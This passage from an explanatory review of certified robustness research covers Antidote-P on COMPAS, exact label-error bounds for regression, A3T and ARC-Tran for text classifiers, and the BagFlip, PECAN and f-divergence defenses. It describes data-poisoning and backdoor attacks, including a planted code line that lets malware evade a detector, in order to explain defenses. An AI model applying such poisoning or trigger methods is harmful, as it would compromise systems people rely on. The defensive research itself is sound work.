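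The trees are very simple, and those for COMPAS and drug use contain only one question. Adding questions makes certification harder because the tool has to allow for the possibility that all the errors are in the branch the input takes. With 0.1% of labels flipped on COMPAS, the certified share falls from 71.5% at depth 1 to 34.0% at depth 3.

### Unequal certification on COMPAS

With 0.4% of labels flipped, Antidote-P certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women and 38.8% of White men in the COMPAS test set, but none for Black people. Meyer and colleagues trace the gap to the training data. The same question gives the best split for every group, but it separates the outcomes of White women more cleanly, with an average impurity of 0.41 against 0.46 for Black people (the maximum for two labels is 0.5). A few flipped labels can therefore change predictions for Black people more easily.

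A certification rate of zero could also reflect loose intervals, so they looked for real counterexamples. They took 100 people from the test set, then repeatedly flipped labels at random and retrained the tree, 10,000 times in all, to see whether any prediction changed. With 3% of labels flipped, predictions changed for half of the Black women in the sample and 37% of the Black men, compared with 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. That supports their explanation, although 100 people in four groups is a small sample and 3% is a much higher error rate than 0.4%.

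With 0.5% of labels flipped, Antidote-P certified 9.3% of predictions as robust and random testing overturned 4%. Whether the remaining 86.7% are robust is unknown.

The group differences also depend on how the user describes the bias. If the user suspects that police and courts treated Black people too harshly, the certified share at 0.4% is about 50% for every group, but at 1.1% it is 32.9% for White people and zero for Black people. If the user suspects that they treated White people too leniently, the gap nearly disappears and Black men have the highest certified share. Both describe much the same injustice, and it isn't obvious how an auditor should choose between them.

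Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that a proof may mean little if the bias model is wrong, that some real biases may not fit their three building blocks, and that a certified prediction may be consistently wrong. They add that using COMPAS as an example does not mean they endorse predicting reoffending by machine.

### Exact answers for linear regression

For linear models the group could remove the undecided cases altogether. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer and colleagues consider a model trained by least squares on records $X$ with labels $y$, where some labels may be wrong. The prediction for a new person $x$ is

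$$\hat y = \underbrace{x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}}_{z}\,y.$$

Because the vector $z$ does not depend on the labels, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels with fixed weights. This makes the worst case easy to find. Multiplying each label's weight by the largest error the label could contain gives its biggest possible effect on the prediction, and the worst case changes the $k$ labels with the biggest effects.

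Suppose a model predicts a salary from four past salaries with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and up to two of those salaries may be $10,000 too low. In the worst case, the first two are wrong, and correcting them would raise the prediction by $4,000 + $3,000 = $7,000. If $7,000 is within the tolerance, the prediction is robust. If not, the two corrected salaries are a counterexample. The method is sound and, unlike Antidote, complete.

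For yes-or-no decisions, the model compares the weighted sum with a cutoff, so label errors change a prediction only if they move the sum across that cutoff. The table shows the percentage of test predictions that label errors could not change.

| Dataset | 0.25% of labels wrong | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage approvals | 88.1 | 61.3 | 33.7 |
| Income above $50,000 (Wisconsin) | 81.4 | 50.7 | 23.3 |
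| Handwritten ones and sevens | 96.3 | 84.4 | 60.8 |

Because the method is exact, the remaining predictions can change. If 1% of the income labels are wrong and nobody knows which, some choice of errors would reverse the prediction for 49.3% of the people in the test set. This is a worst case, and random errors would reverse far fewer. Meyer and colleagues say the most important next technical step is a method that estimates what proportion of the plausible datasets would change a prediction. That proportion seems more useful for most decisions.

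Stability again varied by group. In four of the five US states they examined, predictions were more stable for men than for women, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Stronger regularization, which holds the model's weights closer to zero, made predictions more stable but somewhat less accurate.

The regression method depends on a closed formula that neural networks don't have. Drews and colleagues had suggested neural networks as the natural next target for Antidote's approach, but noted that the randomness in their training makes this difficult. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) have since extended abstract interpretation to gradient training, in which a model adjusts its weights in many small steps. The bounds have to hold through all of these steps.

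### What people want done about unstable predictions

When a developer finds that a prediction could easily have been different, someone has to decide what to do about it. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public about a related problem, in which two models perform equally well but disagree about some people. They did not ask about errors in the data.

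The survey used 358 responses from US adults recruited online. Each participant read about one of eight uses of AI, ranging from tumour detection and tax audits to airline seat upgrades, and rated its fairness on four seven-point scales. They then learned that a second model agreed with human experts as often as the first but made different decisions, and rated the system again. Finally, they chose between pairs of ways to settle the disagreements.

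Learning about the second model did not significantly change the overall fairness ratings, contrary to what Meyer and colleagues had predicted from earlier work in computer science and philosophy. Ratings of the outcomes fell by 0.12 points and ratings of whether it was appropriate to use AI rose by 0.13, so the two roughly cancelled out. The effect may have been small because participants judged a hypothetical system. Meyer and colleagues expect that ratings would have been lower if participants had been told that their own result depended on which model the developer had picked.

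Participants had much clearer views on what to do about disagreements. They chose a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that offered one, and a random choice in only 27.9%, although some philosophers consider randomizing the fairest option. They also disliked keeping the original model's decision, which is the usual practice.

Human review is expensive when many predictions are unstable. If a lender or employer applied the participants' preference to the income model above, with 1% of labels in doubt, about half of cases would go to a person. Meyer and colleagues suggest training a more complex model to reduce disagreements and sending only the remaining ones to an expert. Participants were fairly comfortable with a more complex model, but the survey did not cover combining one with expert review.

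## Training models that resist altered inputs and poisoned data

Antidote checks a learner without changing it, but its results are inconclusive for many predictions. In his papers with Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, Zhang developed ways to train or use models differently so that guarantees are possible. These changes usually reduce accuracy somewhat and sometimes require a lot of computation.

### Writing down the allowed edits

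Small edits can change a text classifier's answer. One model rated a film review positive when it began "a dream cast of solid female talent", and negative when "dream cast" became "dreaming casting". The example comes from Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, who let the user list the edits a model should tolerate. Each rule has a pattern to match, a set of replacements, and a limit on how often it may apply. Two of their rules are:

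- replace "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", at most once
- swap two adjacent vowels, at most once

For the sentence "This house is nice", the first rule allows three choices of last word, counting no change, and the second allows "house" or "huose". That makes six variants, including the original. (Two rules can't alter the same letters, so the "ea" in "pleasant" stays as it is.)

Ideally, training would use whichever variant of a text the model handles worst. This is easy with six variants, but a 300-character text with up to four deleted letters and one mistyped letter has about 20 billion variants. One shortcut is to search only some of them, which may miss the worst. Another is abstract interpretation, which uses intervals to cover many variants at once. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so an interval for each number can cover "nice", "enjoyable" and "pleasant"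 together. The intervals always include the worst variant, but they also include combinations of numbers that match no real word, and training against those can damage the model.

Zhang and colleagues' method, A3T, uses both search and intervals. Intervals work well for synonyms and mistyped letters, which don't change the length of the text. Deletions, insertions and repeated words shift everything after them, so A3T searches for bad cases of those. It also searches over swaps. In the example, it would try both spellings of "house", cover the last three words with intervals for each spelling, and train on the worse result.

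They measured *exhaustive accuracy*, which counts a prediction as correct only if the model is right on every variant. One test used film reviews and allowed up to two deletions of common words such as "the", two repeated words and two synonym swaps. Exhaustive accuracy was 42.4% with normal training, 51.0% with a search method called HotFlip, and 59.8% with A3T. Ordinary accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.7%. Over nine such tests, A3T's exhaustive accuracy averaged 20.3 points above normal training and 6.7 above HotFlip.

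The case for combining the two techniques is weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. On film reviews with swapped and mistyped letters, training with intervals alone gave an exhaustive accuracy of 47.0%, which they describe as much lower than A3T's. Their results table gives A3T 35.2% with HotFlip search and 48.7% with a full search, but the second figure looks like a misprint for 38.7%, the only value consistent with the gains they report. Training with intervals alone therefore seems to have produced the more robust model, though its ordinary accuracy was much lower, at 58.8% compared with at least 70% for A3T.

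### Certificates for text classifiers

A3T improves robustness but does not prove that any particular prediction is robust, and measuring exhaustive accuracy meant running the model on every variant. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) replaced these runs with a proof in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called its state. The classifier's answer depends on the final state.

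Take the phrase "to the movie", and suppose an attacker may delete one of the first two words and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". There are three choices for each edit, so nine variants. Their tool, ARC, avoids reading all nine separately in two ways:

- Variants that begin alike share work. "To the movie" and "to the film" have the same state after two words, so ARC computes it once.
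- Variants at the same stage share an interval. After one deletion from "to the", the text so far is either "to" or "the". If some number in the state is 1 for "to" and 10 for "the", ARC stores the interval from 1 to 10 and reads the next word once for both.

ARC certifies a prediction if every final state within the intervals leads to the same label. Like Antidote, ARC is sound but incomplete. Developers can also use this calculation during training to push the model towards states for which the proof succeeds. The main result is that, for a fixed set of rules, the number of LSTM steps grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Earlier certificates for LSTMs covered substitutions but not deletions or insertions.

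Most language models now use transformers, which are harder to handle this way because each new state depends on all the earlier words. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, get around this by rewriting the calculation. A transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of values $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, one for each word, and a running average needs no memory of the individual entries. If $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$, the average after that word is

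$$f_i = (1-s_i)\,f_{i-1} + s_i\,v_i, \qquad s_i=\frac{w_i}{w_1+\cdots+w_i}.$$

If the average so far is 0.5 with a total weight of 4, and the next word has value 1 and weight 1, the new average is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$. Each step needs only the previous average and total, so ARC's method applies again. The new version, ARC-Tran, must also correct each word's position, since deleting "to" makes "the" the first word.

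The table shows the results on film reviews with up to two repeated words and two synonyms, in percent.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Correct on every variant | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.9 | 63.3 | 9.1 |
| Random edits added | 80.5 | 67.3 | 9.0 |
| HotFlip | 79.8 | 71.2 | 14.2 |
| ARC-Tran | 79.2 | 72.7 | 64.8 |

ARC-Tran's model is only slightly more robust than HotFlip's, but for 65% of reviews, rather than 14%, a user can have proof that the prediction is safe without trying every variant. Zhang and colleagues tested a transformer with only one layer, whereas large language models have dozens, and they left out layer normalization, a standard component. The rewritten calculation is also slower on graphics processors because it handles words in sequence rather than all at once.

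Zhang also worked with Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni on counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed a decision, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. Their 2024 method trains the classifier and the explanations together, so that the explanations provably stay valid if retraining changes the model slightly.

### Outvoting planted examples

An attacker who can change the training data can also mount a *backdoor attack*, poisoning the data so that the model misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears in the input. For example, the attacker might add a particular line of code to harmless programs in a malware detector's training set. The detector learns to associate that line with safe software, and the attacker then inserts it into malware to avoid detection. A defense has to handle changes to the training data and the input together.

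*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) builds on bagging, a simpler defense that trains many models, each on a small random sample of the data, and takes a vote. Jia, Cao and Gong had already derived guarantees for bagging in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). Suppose an attacker controls 0.5% of the training set and each sample has 100 examples. The chance that a sample contains none of the attacker's examples is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%, so the attacker can influence at most 39% of the votes. A label that would win 95% of the votes without the attack still gets at least 56% with it.

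This argument fails once more than half of the samples are likely to contain a planted example. For samples of 100, that happens when about 0.69% of the training set is planted. The argument also doesn't cover triggers.

BagFlip adds noise to each sample and to the test input by changing each feature, such as a pixel, to a different value with some probability. It does the same to training labels if the attacker might alter them. The noise can undo or imitate a small change by the attacker, so the altered data looks much like the original.

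To see how this limits an attack, take a trigger that changes one black pixel to white, and noise that flips each pixel with probability 0.2. The original pixel comes out black 80% of the time, and the altered one 20% of the time. Suppose a label wins 95% of votes on the original input. In the worst case, those votes come from every run in which the pixel is black (80%) and from three quarters of the runs in which it is white (15%). After the attack, black runs make up only 20% of the total and white runs 80%, so the label's share is

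$$0.2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.8 = 0.8.$$

The label still wins, and by the same calculation it needs more than 87.5% of the original votes to be safe. For a full backdoor attack, BagFlip must also count how many planted examples each sample might contain and how many features differ in each. Zhang and colleagues grouped the possibilities so that a computer can do this in reasonable time.

BagFlip can't train a model on every possible noisy sample, so it trains 1,000 models and estimates the vote shares from those. Its certificates therefore hold only with high probability (the experiments used a confidence level of 99.9%), and the developer has to train new models after a fixed number of predictions. Training 1,000 models on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, took about 16 hours on one graphics processor.

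*Certified accuracy* is the percentage of test cases that a model gets right with a certificate covering the stated attack. Against an attacker who changed one pixel in each of 1.5% of the MNIST training images, BagFlip's certified accuracy was 33.4%, while bagging's was zero. Bagging did better when the attacker could completely change 0.4% of the training images. Its certified accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 60.6% for BagFlip at the same noise level, because BagFlip's noise harmed the models without hiding the attack.

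Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with two earlier defenses against backdoors, FeatFlip and RAB. In the table, the attacker may change one feature of the test input, and in the last column the attacker also poisons the training data. For the images of ones and sevens, the attacker may change a training image's label instead of a pixel.

| Task | Defense | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, trigger only | Certified, with poisoning |
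|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | FeatFlip | 98 | 36 | 0 (at 0.5%) |
| | BagFlip | 97 | 81 | 60 (at 0.5%) |
| Digits 0 and 1 | RAB | 100 | 74.4 | 0 (at 1.5%) |
| | BagFlip | 99.5 | 98.0 | 95.8 (at 1.5%) |
| Two classes of CIFAR10 photographs | RAB | 73.3 | 0 | 0 (at 0.1%) |
| | BagFlip | 71.7 | 41.0 | 34.6 (at 0.1%) |

The comparison with FeatFlip is rough because FeatFlip needed too much memory to run on the full dataset, so its figures come from a test with only 100 training examples. These are also easy tasks with two classes. On all ten classes of CIFAR10, and on the malware dataset EMBER, BagFlip could certify almost nothing against backdoors.

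### One model for each part of the data

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, removed the randomness. PECAN works in three steps:

1. Split the training set into separate parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each example to one part, and train one neural network on each.
2. For a test input, use an existing verifier to check whether each network's answer would survive any allowed trigger.
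3. Predict the label with the most votes, and calculate from the certified votes how much poisoning the result can withstand.

Adding or removing one training example affects only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose a malware detector uses 50 parts. For some file, 38 networks classify it as "malware" with a certificate, 7 classify it as "safe" with a certificate, and the verifier can't certify the other 5. PECAN counts those 5 as votes for "safe", which is the worst case.

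If the attacker has corrupted 12 parts whose networks voted "malware", the count becomes $38-12=26$ for "malware" and $7+5+12=24$ for "safe", so the prediction stands. With 13 corrupted parts the count is 25 to 25. PECAN breaks ties in favour of the label with the lower number. If "safe" is label 0 and "malware" is label 1, the attacker wins the tie, and the prediction survives 12 corrupted parts but not 13. The general rule in the paper is

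$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-N_3-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the certified votes for the leading label and the runner-up, $N_3$ is the number of uncertified votes, and $t$ is 1 if the leader would lose a tie and 0 otherwise. Here it gives $(38-7-5-1)/2 = 12.5$, rounded down to 12. (With the label numbers reversed, the result would be 13.) The number $r$ counts added and removed examples. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, because the new version may land in a different part, so this certificate covers only six altered examples.

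The certificate has no chance of error, and the developer can reuse the networks indefinitely. If the training set is already poisoned, the certificate also guarantees that the clean data would have produced the same prediction.

Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with BagFlip on MNIST, CIFAR10 and EMBER, with a trigger that could change one feature. They set the number of parts so that the two had similar ordinary accuracy. On MNIST they used 3,000 parts, so each network trained on about 20 images. PECAN's certified accuracy was higher than BagFlip's on all three datasets at every level of poisoning they tested.

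The number of parts also limits how large a certificate can be. With 100 parts, even a unanimous vote can withstand only about 50 added or removed examples, or 25 altered ones (0.05% of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images). Using more parts raises the limit but leaves each network with less data, which makes it less accurate.

They also ran real attacks. In one, the attacker poisoned 0.1% of EMBER's training set and then changed three features of each malware file. The table shows the outcomes in percent. Certified defenses can abstain when they have no proof.

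| Defense | Attack succeeded | Malware caught | Abstained on malware | Correct on clean test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 32.8 | – | 98.4 |
| Isolation Forest (filters out unusual training data) | 28.7 | 71.3 | – | 94.2 |
| DPA (splits the data, ignores triggers) | 33.9 | 41.9 | 24.2 | 79.1 |
| CROWN-IBP (certifies against triggers only) | 6.6 | 28.9 | 64.5 | 62.0 |
| FPA (splits the features instead of the examples) | 0.7 | 34.3 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
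| PECAN | 2.2 | 29.5 | 68.4 | 42.4 |
| PECAN, always answering | 25.5 | 74.5 | – | 89.2 |

PECAN nearly eliminated successful attacks, but mostly by abstaining. It also abstained on 56% of the clean test set, which would be hard to accept in a working malware detector. Without abstentions, it was only slightly better than Isolation Forest at stopping the attack, and less accurate on clean files.

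FPA did better than PECAN on this attack, but it is weak against larger triggers that can appear in different places. When Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding small patches to MNIST images, FPA abstained every time, while PECAN classified 80.9% of the altered images correctly and let only 0.5% of attacks succeed. But DPA had the same results as PECAN in that test, so certifying against the trigger did not improve them.

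Verification is slow for larger models. Zhang and colleagues report that certifying one image with a stronger verifier took 42 minutes for 100 ResNets, a standard network design. They also warn that an attacker might try to make PECAN abstain rather than give a wrong answer, and suggest sending those cases to a person.

### A wider range of attacks

BagFlip limits how many features an attacker may change, so slightly brightening a whole image counts as changing every pixel, even if nobody would notice. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, let the user set four separate limits: how many training examples the attacker may corrupt, how far each example's features may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. The user can measure the distance between inputs in several ways, including by the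 total size of the change. The framework allows BagFlip's random flips as a special case, along with Gaussian noise and several other kinds.

BagFlip's exact calculation is practical only for simple kinds of noise, and each new combination of noise and attack would need its own derivation. Rose and Oprea instead use *f-divergences*, a family of measures of how different two probability distributions are. If the noisy data looks similar enough with and without the attack, the vote cannot change by much. They group the random samples by how many corrupted examples each contains, and bound the overall difference by

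$$D \le \sum_i \beta_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the chance that a sample contains $i$ corrupted examples and $\delta_i$ is the largest difference that $i$ such examples could make. In the earlier case of 100-example samples and 0.5% corruption, about 61% of samples contain no corrupted example, 30% contain one and 9% contain more. If the test input is unaltered, the first group contributes nothing. A new kind of noise needs only new values of $\delta_i$.

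Rose and Oprea used this method to produce the first certificates that combine random subsampling with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise against attackers whose changes are limited in size. They say voting among many models is still the most popular way to achieve provable robustness against poisoning, so the burden of training many models remains. Their threat model is narrower than PECAN's in one respect, because the attacker may replace training examples but not add or remove any.
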